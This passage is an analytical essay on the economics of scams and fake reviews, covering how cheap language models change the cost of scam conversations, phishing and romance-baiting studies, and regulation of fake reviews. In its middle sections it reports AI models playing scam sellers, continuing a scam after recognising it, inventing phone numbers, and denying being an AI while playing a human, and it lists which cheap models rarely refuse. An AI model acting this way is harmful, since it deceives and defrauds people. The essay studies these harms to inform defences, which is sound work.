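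The combined effect can be very large. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 to a scammer and a conversation costs $20. Suppose also that the scammer, shown one potential victim and one other person, can pick out the potential victim nine times in ten. If one person in 100,000 would pay, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 potential victims. On Herley's curve, the most profitable strategy reaches about 0.19% of them, or four people. If only one person in a million would pay, the number of victims found falls about a thousandfold, so in practice the scammer finds nobody.

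So a tenfold drop in the density of potential victims can cut the number found a thousandfold, but only with particular settings. In another of Herley's examples, where a victim is worth nine times the cost of an attempt, the number found falls 24-fold when density drops from one person in ten to one in 100. In general, the number of victims found falls faster than their density, and the effect is strongest when they are already rare.

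Two further problems protect people from scams that few would fall for. First, the scammer may run out of money. If each conversation costs $20 and an average of one in 1,000 leads to a payment, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding the first victim. Second, scammers need experience with many potential victims to learn to recognise them, but they won't find many until they have learned.

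### When a reply costs two cents

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, expected LLMs to remove this protection. They argued that the real limit on scams was the labour of persuading the people who replied, and that one scammer with a laptop could soon run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Most of the worry at the time was instead that AI would write better scam emails.

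If a conversation cost 2 cents instead of $20 in Herley's model, the scammer's most profitable strategy would reach about 1,640 of the 2,000 potential victims (82%) instead of four. This assumes the same population of 200 million and the same ability to recognise potential victims. The scammer would also hold conversations with about 36 million people who never pay, but who would lose time and perhaps some of their trust in strangers.

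The most profitable story also changes once conversations cost 2 cents. In the table, the plausible story then earns twice as much as the outlandish one, so people who could rely on recognising a ridiculous email would face a more believable one. A budget of $10,000 also buys 500,000 conversations instead of 500, and the scammer learns more about who pays from each failure, which costs only 2 cents.

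This assumes that a machine persuades people as well as a person does, and that the scammer can reach 200 million people and collect the money. Experiments have tested the first assumption, but none has tested the whole scheme.

### From a click to a week of conversation

The first of these experiments tested only the opening message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. They sent each person one of four kinds of email and counted how many people clicked the link.

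| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for information about each recipient, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand, while using the AI system cost about four cents per person.

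The equal scores are less precise than they look because each group had only about 25 people, and a single click changed a group's result by four percentage points. The experts also sent the same well-made email to their whole group, which worked because everyone in it was connected to a university. The experiment therefore compared AI tailoring with a good general email, which might do much worse with a more varied audience.

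Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They valued each success at $136 and assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to one, a typical rate for legitimate online marketing. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and said that this probably made their profit estimates too high. The omission is serious for a scam that needs a conversation. At 2.35%, about 43 people have to click for one to pay. If a human scammer spent ten minutes with each of them, earning $136 would take about seven hours. That is $19 an hour, little more than half the average American wage they used for comparison.

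*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, published in December 2025, examined the labour in romance-baiting operations through interviews with 145 people who had worked in them between 2022 and 2025. Most were trafficking survivors who had sent the messages, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer and AI specialist.

These operations divide the work into three stages. Workers first send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and ask those who respond about their age, job, family and experience of investing. Their team then decides whether each person is worth pursuing. Herley described the same selection, but here it happens during the conversation. Next, the workers follow scripts for weeks or months to build a relationship with the victim. Finally, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest through a fake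 site. One survivor said that a copy of such a site cost a little over $200, so the technology was already cheap.

The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% of them worked on the first two stages. Other divisions may divide the work differently, but this figure gives a rough sense of what share of the staff a machine might replace if it could build trust as well as the workers do.

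To test this, the researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI system. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

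The gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so one app may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and an experienced scammer might have done better. Installing an app is much easier than handing over savings, and the volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, whereas many real targets would have stopped replying. The study gives good evidence that an AI system can keep up a friendship for a week without the other person realising what it is, but weak evidence that it persuades people better than a professional scammer.

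### What a conversation costs

Neither experiment measured what it would cost to talk someone into paying. *I Do Intend to Deliver*, published in November 2026, came closer, using a common scam on buy-and-sell sites. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. A buyer who hesitates can pay $35 first and the rest on delivery.

The study tested ten current AI models as the seller. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded, and played both sides itself. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. When the model agreed to act as the seller, the three more trusting buyers paid in roughly nine out of ten conversations. The guarded buyer, who wanted some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in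 21%.

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. The table compares these costs with those of employing a person who earns $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used, and spends ten minutes with each buyer.

| Who talks to the buyer | Cost per conversation | Break-even rate for $70 | Break-even rate for $35 |
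|---|---|---|---|
| A person at $5.47 an hour | 91 cents | 1 in 77 | 1 in 38 |
| An AI model, both sides | 1.5 cents | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 2,300 |

These rates cover only the conversation. A scammer would also have to post listings, replace accounts the site closed and find a way to collect the money. For small fees like this one, those other costs may now matter more than the cost of the conversation.

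The simulated buyers can't show how many real people would pay. Their instructions told them they wanted the furniture, were willing to pay for delivery and would send the money if the seller met certain conditions. They also knew they were in a simulation. Many real buyers would insist on collecting the furniture, recognise the scam or lose interest. Because one model played both sides, a high payment rate could reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

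The experiment is better evidence about cost and the models' willingness to run a scam. The AI costs so little that the buyers' realism hardly affects whether a scam would cover that cost. If real people paid only a hundredth as often as the simulated buyers, one conversation in 163 would still end in payment. If each victim pays $70, that is about 28 times the rate needed to cover the AI's cost.

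### Why scam compounds still use people

The scam operations described in the interviews for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* had not replaced their workers with AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies, but none described AI running the whole relationship. Their main explanation was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

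A scam compound can force people to work for little or nothing, and each worker may handle dozens of conversations at once. A romance scam takes far more messages than a sale of patio furniture.

Even so, the comparison may be out of date. The conversations about furniture cost roughly a quarter of a cent per message. At that price, 40 messages a day for two months would cost $6. The true cost would be higher, because the AI system has to process some of the earlier conversation each time it replies. But victims of these scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even a much higher cost would be small by comparison. Police raids may also push the syndicates towards AI, since software doesn't need a guarded compound.

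Small-time criminals have also changed less than many people predicted. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 threads about AI from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 closely. Experienced programmers said that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary coding. Beginners gained little from it and did better with ready-made tools. People claiming to be the developers of one heavily publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

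The study did find effects in areas that criminals had already largely automated, including social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. This fits the cost argument quite well. Most of the forum users were interested in hacking, where free scripts had already removed much of the labour, so AI could save them less work.

Forum posts are limited evidence because the study covers the cybercrime underground, while organised crime groups run the large compounds. People who have found a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. But Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone selling criminal tools has good reason to boast about AI that works, so the lack of convincing examples is informative.

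Victims' reports also show AI in only a small part of known fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI tied $893 million of this, or about 4%, to AI. These losses came from 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total. The average loss in these complaints was just under $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI made the losses larger, because swindlers may use it more in schemes that were already expensive for victims.

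Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts those losses at $632 million, about 7% of all reported investment losses. It also reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low.

The FBI's count of scams involving AI is probably too low, because a victim who didn't notice the AI had no reason to mention it. In the week-long WhatsApp study, nearly everyone who began to suspect the AI partner eventually decided it was human. As AI gets better at conversation, counts based on victims' reports will miss a larger share of these scams. A mention of AI also doesn't prove that the scam would have failed without it. The FBI first published these figures in 2025, so they can't yet show a trend.

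### Models that refuse, and models that protect the buyer

Companies that make AI models can restore some of the difficulty of running a scam by training the models not to help. The forum study found that such restrictions work better than their reputation. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them were harder to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Models that people ran on their own computers avoided this problem but were slower and less useful.

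The ten models in *I Do Intend to Deliver* behaved very differently. xAI's Grok refused in all 120 conversations. Meta's Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55. Anthropic's Opus played the seller in 113, but in 88 of those it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay anything until the furniture arrived. Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT usually took the money from trusting buyers but agreed to payment on delivery with almost all guarded ones.

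At the other extreme, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got the buyer to pay in 93% of the conversations in which it played the seller. It sometimes gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number, and the buyer paid every time it did. Asking an online seller for a name and number is therefore a poor way to check whether the seller is a person.

Models sometimes continued a scam after recognising it. In 133 conversations, the model acting as seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. Sometimes the model reasoned that the sale was honest because the seller meant to deliver, although no furniture existed. The study recommends that models consider what the other person stands to lose rather than whether the seller means to deliver.

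A model that requires payment on delivery stops the swindler but can still help an honest person, who might well use AI to answer questions about free furniture and charge for delivery. Refusing the job would stop both, so requiring payment on delivery does better on Surden's test of least constraint. Emails are harder because, as Heiding and colleagues note, a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

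The larger weakness is that swindlers can choose their model. DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM each cost less than half a cent per payment, and together they refused only one of 480 conversations. If a few cheap models still rarely refuse, refusals by other models protect people only from swindlers who don't switch to the cheap ones.

### Detectors

AI can also help to recognise scams. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to rate how suspicious a set of emails was. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails, including all nine that human experts had written, and none of the legitimate ones. But there were only 18 legitimate emails, and a detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of them.

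False alarms matter because most emails are honest, so the detector, like Herley's scammer, is looking for something rare. Suppose one email in 1,000 is phishing, and a detector catches 97% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will give about ten false warnings for every correct one, and people who get that many may well start to ignore the warnings.

Long scams are harder to detect because most of the messages are harmless. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three commercial content filters on 250 artificial conversations covering the early stages of romance-baiting. None of the filters correctly identified any of these conversations, which contained compliments and questions about the victim's day. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did flag 98% of conversations about fake tax demands, which contain threats and urgent requests for money.

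The researchers suggest looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example whether sudden intimacy leads to talk of investments. But scammers usually move their targets to an encrypted app early on, so a dating site may have only the first few messages. Software on the victim's phone could check the rest if the victim let it read private messages.

Asking the other person whether they are an AI doesn't help much. When the researchers asked this of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were playing a human character, the models kept up the pretence every time.

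### Decoys that waste a scammer's time

Herley proposed that defenders answer scam emails while posing as promising victims, so that the scammer spends time on people who will never pay. In one of Herley's examples, cutting the density of potential victims from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number of victims found 3,500-fold. Reaching the lower density with decoys alone would take nine decoys for every real person, which was hardly practical when volunteers had to write every reply.

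LLMs also make it cheap to run decoys, such as the system that Siadati and colleagues built to collect mule account numbers. Decoys could work very well against a scammer who relies on human labour. In the earlier table, the outlandish story made a profit of $16,000 when each conversation cost $20. If 1,000 decoys also replied, they would add $20,000 to the scammer's costs and turn the profit into a $4,000 loss.

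The same 1,000 decoys would cost a scammer who uses AI only $20, or 2 cents each. Wiping out the $39,900 profit on the plausible story would take about two million decoy conversations. If the defenders also paid 2 cents for each, they would spend about as much as the scammer lost.

Decoys can still hurt scammers if they last long enough to reach the people who collect the money. Insiders said that compounds leave the final stage to their most skilled staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work, and the researchers expect this to continue even if AI takes over the earlier stages. A decoy that gets that far takes up these workers' time, which is still expensive. It may also obtain the details of a mule account, which a bank can close no matter how little the scammer spent on the conversation.

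## Fake reviews

A single fake review can reach everyone who looks at a product, whereas a scammer in a long conversation has to win over one person at a time. Shoppers trust reviews because they expect most reviewers to be customers with nothing to gain.

Shoppers can learn something from a positive review only if the seller of a bad product can't profitably fake one. Suppose a fake five-star review costs $20 and brings in $8 of extra profit. Sellers won't buy it, so a five-star review comes from a pleased customer. If the cost falls to 10 cents, sellers of good and bad products will both buy fakes, and shoppers will learn very little from five-star reviews.

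A convincing fake needs more than words, and AI helps with some parts much more than others.

| What a fake needs | What AI changes |
|---|---|
| Text | Costs almost nothing and can differ every time |
| An account with a history | AI can write the earlier reviews, but the account may still need its own phone number or payment card |
| Often, a real purchase | Very little |
| Getting past the site's filters | Helps against filters that check wording, less against those that check accounts and timing |

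The text of a fake review now costs almost nothing to generate. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's past prices for its models. In March 2023, the company's cheap model cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments it bills by. An average review on the site the paper studies has 33 words, or roughly 45 tokens, so the text of a million reviews would have cost about $90.

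### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Before AI, people on the website Fiverr offered to write hotel reviews for $5. That was enough to fake a review on TripAdvisor, which accepted reviews from anyone. Expedia accepted a review only from someone who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so faking one there also cost a night's stay and left a card payment that might identify the faker. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) used this difference to test whether cost keeps fakes out.

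The researchers compared each hotel's reviews on the two sites and checked whether the gap was wider where someone had more reason to cheat, rather than trying to spot individual fakes. The owner of a single independent hotel gains a lot from better reviews and risks only that hotel's reputation. A company with many hotels risks the reputation of all of them if a manager gets caught.

The gap was wider where they expected it. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 with one or two stars, so the extra fakes equalled about a fifth of the average number of each kind.

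This is good evidence because comparing the same hotel on two sites removes differences in hotel quality. The neighbours of independent hotels did worse, which would be hard to explain if TripAdvisor's users simply liked independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The estimates don't show how many fakes there were in total, because they only compare one kind of hotel with another.

Expedia's booking requirement is like the fence in Surden's theory, a visible and deliberate barrier. On TripAdvisor, the main barrier was the effort of writing reviews and finding accounts to post them, which five dollars was enough to overcome.

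### A free product in return for five stars

Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes a fake review more expensive, but a seller can pay for the purchase. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Facebook groups where Amazon sellers did this openly. On an average day in 2020, it found about 23 such groups with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Research assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020.

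A seller posted a picture of the product and some search terms, since a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The reviewer found the product, paid the normal price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review. Sellers preferred long reviews with photographs. Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase", even if the reviewer had never opened the box. The seller then refunded the money through PayPal and, for about 15% of products, paid the reviewer extra, averaging $6.24.

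The seller's main cost is therefore the product given away, plus sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. He et al. calculate this cost for two products that both sell for $25, one of which is lower quality and so costs less to make. The table shows the steps, using their tax and fee rates and an 8% commission.

| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and fees on the reviewer's purchase | $4.37 | $4.37 |
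| Total cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8 | $3 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If *m* is the seller's profit margin before commission, as a share of the price, the number of extra sales needed is

(1.175 − *m*) / (*m* − 0.08).

The price cancels out. The worse product has the higher margin, so its seller pays less for each fake review and earns more from each customer the review attracts. Reviews would stay informative if faking them were more expensive and less profitable for sellers of worse products.

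A fake review can reach many shoppers, so it needs to persuade only a very small fraction of them to pay for itself. If 1,000 people see the cheaper product's page, the review breaks even when it persuades about one in 400 of them to buy.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, average ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and weekly sales rose from about 16 to 20. If a seller buys ten reviews and gains four sales a week, the product that costs $15 to make needs 24 extra sales to break even, which takes six weeks. The one that costs $20 needs 81, which takes about 20 weeks. Breaking even would take longer in practice, because the four extra sales include the reviewers' own purchases. Sales stayed higher for several weeks but fell after the recruiting stopped, so an average campaign might have paid for itself with the first product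 but lost money with the second.

Sellers also cut prices and advertised more during these campaigns, which could explain some of the extra sales. To separate the effects, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers around that time, so they got little benefit from the reviews. The other products ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower than these 74, and a lower rank means more sales. The researchers report the same gap as 45.5%, using the lower rank as the base. Sales rank doesn't measure the number of sales, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to advertising or discounts.

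### What happened when the buying stopped

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could do good. An excellent new product has no reviews, so its maker may struggle to get its first customers. Such sellers may have the most to gain from fakes, because satisfied customers will come back and recommend the product. If they therefore buy the most fakes, then fakes work like advertising and can even make ratings more accurate.

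He and colleagues tested this by following the products after their sellers stopped recruiting. Ratings ended up lower than when the campaigns began, and the share of one-star reviews rose. The rise was steepest for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting started. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of these products' new reviews were one-star. The typical buyer of a young product seems to have been disappointed, though a few excellent products may have used fake reviews to get established.

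Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products. The deletions took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while the average campaign lasted 23 days. The products also kept their better positions in search results for at least two months after recruiting ended. Amazon has mixed incentives because fake reviews damage its reputation, but it earns a commission on the sales they produce, including $2 each time a paid reviewer buys a $25 product in the lower commission category.

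### Telling real reviews from invented ones

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise fake reviews by reading them. In the study, 288 adults in Britain read 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest. Its prompt specified a casual tone, varied lengths and about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

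The participants were right 50.8% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. They called 36% of the fake reviews fake, but also 34% of the real ones. A British government study estimated in 2023 that at least one review in ten is fake. If the share were one in ten, about 10% of the reviews called fake by a shopper who judged as the participants did would be fake, about the same as if the shopper had picked reviews at random.

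People were most suspicious of enthusiastic reviews with high ratings. This made them better at spotting fake praise but more likely to reject real praise, and it left them vulnerable to fake complaints.

Seven AI models did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. They were strongly biased towards labelling reviews as real, and together caught only about 9% of the fakes. One of them, Grok-3, labelled every review as real. The model that had written the fakes detected hardly any of them.

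These were general-purpose models from early 2025, and nobody had trained them for the task. The participants and models also saw only the review and the product details, whereas a review site can check when an account was opened, what else it has reviewed and whether 40 similar accounts appeared on the same afternoon. The experiment is strong evidence against judging reviews by their wording, but it doesn't rule out finding fakes by other means. Trustpilot, a large site for reviews of businesses, removes about 6% of its incoming reviews as fake, and its automated systems find most of them.

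The experiment also treated "written by AI" and "fake" as the same thing. Outside a laboratory, even a perfect detector of AI text would delete some honest reviews and keep some fake ones. A customer who has little time, or who struggles with written English, may ask a chatbot to turn a few honest notes about a real purchase into a paragraph, and the review is as useful as one the customer typed. A paid reviewer on Facebook may write praise without AI for a product they have never opened.

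### Trustpilot reviews after new AI models came out

Lerman and colleagues used the timing of reviews so that they didn't have to recognise AI text. They compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut a price. The sample contained 2.8 million reviews of some 72,000 companies. About 60% were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. If people were using AI to invent customers, the unverified reviews should have changed more than the verified ones.

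Unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, their share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and their share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The change was largest three to five days after an event. Days on which one company received between 20 and 99 reviews also became slightly more common for a short time.

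Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms used AI to attack their rivals. If a site notices fake praise, the obvious suspect is the firm being praised, but a fake complaint could have come from anyone. Meng and colleagues found that people tend to believe fake complaints, which would make the tactic more attractive.

It seems at least as plausible that angry customers tried out a new model by asking it to write a complaint they had been putting off. That would also produce more one-star reviews from people without a verified purchase, and all of them could be honest. This explains the sudden bursts less well, but the evidence for the bursts is weaker. Trustpilot may also have changed its filters. The total number of reviews did not measurably rise and their wording did not become more alike, which both count against a wave of invented customers.

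The effect came from new models. Price cuts alone made no clear difference, as one would expect when the text of a review already costs about a hundredth of a cent. A further cut saves a faker almost nothing, but a better model might write a more believable review.

### American fines and the first cases

The FTC had pursued fake reviews under its general powers for years before a specific rule took effect in October 2024. The rule bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, as well as reviews by employees or relatives who hide their connection to the company, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. It also bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, whether a human or a machine wrote them. Honest customers can still use AI to help write their reviews.

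The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counted as one violation, and one in 2,700 led to the maximum, the expected penalty would be about $20 per review. That would double the cost of a fake review for the cheaper product in the earlier example. For a company with an American address, this is a serious deterrent even if enforcement is rare. But He and colleagues found that most of the Amazon sellers they could locate were in mainland China, where an American penalty is much harder to collect.

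The FTC moved slowly at first. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) explains that the letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies. The agency had not decided that any company had broken the rule, and gave them five days to respond.

A much more serious case followed in May 2026, when the Department of Justice and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner after a referral from the FTC. The FTC alleges that the company created thousands of fake listings for local repair businesses. According to the complaint, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026), the company had no technicians of its own and often failed to find a qualified firm to do the work. Its employees and their relatives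 allegedly posted five-star reviews, some with photographs taken from real people, and the company allegedly bought others. Minnesota filed a similar suit. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026), one "Lance Smith" had posted dozens of five-star reviews, including some for electrical contractors in Minnesota.

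The FTC says the company used fake reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. Bringing an average back up to 4.5 stars takes seven five-star reviews for every one-star review. At Fiverr's old price of $5 per review, offsetting each honest complaint would have cost $35. With AI, the text costs a fraction of a cent, so the remaining expense is finding seven accounts to post from.

### The order against Rytr

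Regulators could also act against companies that sold tools for writing reviews. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that included a generator for reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could type in a few words and get a review full of details the user had never mentioned. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop offering the review generator.

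In December 2025 the FTC withdrew the order on its own initiative, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. By then the commissioners who had supported the case had left.

The argument for the order is that hardly anyone has an honest use for thousands of reviews, and that a tool that makes up details will produce false statements even for a customer who means well. Two commissioners objected in 2024 that the tool could also help people draft truthful reviews, and that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted a false one. When the FTC withdrew the order, it said that the original complaint did not meet the legal standard and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

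The critics were right that a complete ban went too far. It fails Surden's test of least constraint, and it would have achieved little, because any general chatbot can write a review. But instead of withdrawing the whole order, the FTC could have narrowed it to let Rytr polish what users told it and bar it from adding details they hadn't supplied. That restriction would not have burdened honest customers.

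### Britain puts a duty on review sites

Britain has put more of the burden on the sites. Since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, previously had to go to court. It can now decide itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

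The CMA's best-known results on reviews came from an investigation that began in 2020, under the older law. In 2025 Google and Amazon promised to get better at detecting fake reviews and to punish businesses that use them. Google also agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught boosting their ratings. Such a warning could cost a business more than its fake reviews earn, even without a fine, because it drives away the customers the reviews were meant to attract.

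Making sites responsible has the same advantage as making banks share the cost of refunds. Amazon can see a foreign seller's accounts and sales and can cut the seller off, whereas a regulator might spend months trying to find the seller. The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable steps. A site that fears a large fine may delete honest reviews, and the customers who wrote them have few ways to object.

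### What a verified purchase is worth

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems now need trustworthy proof of purchase, since neither people nor machines can judge the text. Requiring a purchase restores a cost that AI can't remove, and in the earlier example it raises the price of a fake review from a fraction of a cent to $19.37. But the reviewers on Facebook were already making purchases. A study by He and colleagues found that 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted carried the "verified purchase" label, compared with 96% of those it kept, so the label barely helped shoppers predict which reviews would be deleted.

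The protection a purchase gives depends on what the seller has to give away. A download costs the seller nothing to supply, so with the same tax and fees as before, a fake review costs 17.5% of the price, and one extra sale pays for five fake reviews. A hotel with empty rooms is in a similar position.

Proof of purchase works much better against attacks on rivals. A seller who wants to leave a verified one-star review on a competitor's $25 product must pay about $26.64 with tax, most of which goes to the competitor. The attacker may also gain little, because customers who are put off may buy from a third seller. If AI is mainly helping firms attack each other, as Lerman and colleagues suspect, verification deals with most of the new problem.

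Accepting only verified reviews would shut out many honest reviewers, including anyone who received the product as a gift or bought it in a shop. It would also make businesses look better than they are. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews of the same company average about one star lower than verified ones. Fake complaints may explain some of that gap, but Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers prefer to stay anonymous and that businesses invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Showing separate averages for verified and unverified reviews would keep the complaints and let readers decide how much to trust them.

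Some fraud occurs in markets where review sites have no transaction to check, such as when a homeowner finds a plumber through an online listing and pays over the phone. Premium Home Service allegedly operated in this kind of market.

A site that does handle the sale could lower a product's search position when it deletes the product's fake reviews, as he and his colleagues suggest. Delay could also help, as it does with suspicious bank payments. The site could wait 60 days before letting a new review affect search results. Half of Amazon's deletions came within 53 days, so many fakes would disappear before they improved the seller's position. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, which would hurt a small business with a good product and no reviews.

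## Persuasion and prices tailored to one person

A fake review is the same for every shopper, but a door-to-door seller can notice the car in the drive, ask about the children, try another argument when the first one fails, and drop the price just enough to make the sale. At 20 minutes a house, though, the seller can visit only 24 houses in an eight-hour day. Companies that wanted to reach a million people showed them all the same advertisement, and most shops charged everybody the same price.

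### Mistakes that sellers can predict

Psychologists have found that people make many of the same mistakes in judging risks and prices. A price of $9.99 seems closer to $9 than to $10. Legal scholars had mostly treated such mistakes as fixed, so that a regulator could allow for them with measures such as rewording a safety warning. Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, objected that sellers respond to these mistakes too. A manufacturer that gains when customers underestimate a danger will use advertising, promotions and prices to make the danger seem smaller, even when the law requires a warning.

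Hanson and Kysar called firms' exploitation of their customers' mistakes "market manipulation". They thought competition would spread it, because a firm that refuses to do it can lose business to one that does. In a companion article, they collected evidence from petrol stations, supermarkets and, above all, the cigarette industry.

Fifteen years later the theory had barely affected consumer law. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) suggested that this was partly because the harm was small. A customer might pay a little extra or buy something on impulse. Sellers had to use the same trick on everybody, and a change that worked on some customers put others off. A salesperson could adapt to one customer but had little information and couldn't rearrange the shop. Calo worried that firms could now combine the salesperson's personal approach with the scale of mass advertising, a combination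 he called "the systemization of the personal".

Calo described how a firm could search its sales records for circumstances in which people spend more than usual. If they paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm could exploit the pattern without knowing its cause. He also described persuasion profiling, in which a firm learns which arguments work on each person. Someone who follows the crowd would see toothpaste advertised as "best selling", while someone who hates to miss out would see "while supplies last".

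A firm could also choose when to approach each person. In 1972 the FTC gave people who bought from door-to-door sellers a cooling-off period, partly because they hadn't chosen when to shop. A phone lets sellers reach people all day. Calo imagines a doughnut shop texting a dieter when he is least able to resist.

Calo admitted that some of this was speculation. Early signs included a patent application for advertising designed with behavioural economists, and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people. The patent application shows that a company was interested in the idea, but not that the idea worked.

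### A dinner with Donald Trump

In 2016 American Horizons, a political action committee (a group that raises money to support or oppose candidates), offered donors a chance to win dinner with Donald Trump. Its website looked much like the Trump campaign's, but the committee had no connection to the campaign. According to the small print, the prize was a pair of tickets to a Trump fundraising event. The committee raised more than $1.1 million that year. It spent $31,000, or less than 3%, supporting the campaign, and much of that went through a company its founder owned.

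Groups like this used to raise money by post, so they had to build a list of donors or buy an expensive one. American Horizons instead spent $108,000 on Facebook advertisements in three weeks. Facebook had already identified likely Trump supporters among its users, and any advertiser could pay to reach them.

The table uses invented figures to show how much such a service is worth to someone running a misleading appeal. Each donor gives $50, and the appeal needs 1,000 donors.

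| | Shown to everyone | Shown to likely donors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewers who give | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Viewers needed | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Cost per viewer | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Result on takings of $50,000 | $50,000 loss | $40,000 profit |
| Complaints, if 1 viewer in 100,000 complains | 100 | 5 |

Targeting makes the appeal profitable even though each viewer costs twice as much to reach. In Herley's model of scams, targeting raises the proportion of potential victims among the people reached.

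The last row shows that targeting also helps the scammer by making the scam harder to detect. Fewer people see it without falling for it, and those who do see it tend to want it to be true. Investigators may never see it. They can set up false profiles, but they must first guess who the likely victims are and then imitate their browsing and shopping. In the break-even formula, this lowers *q*, the chance of punishment.

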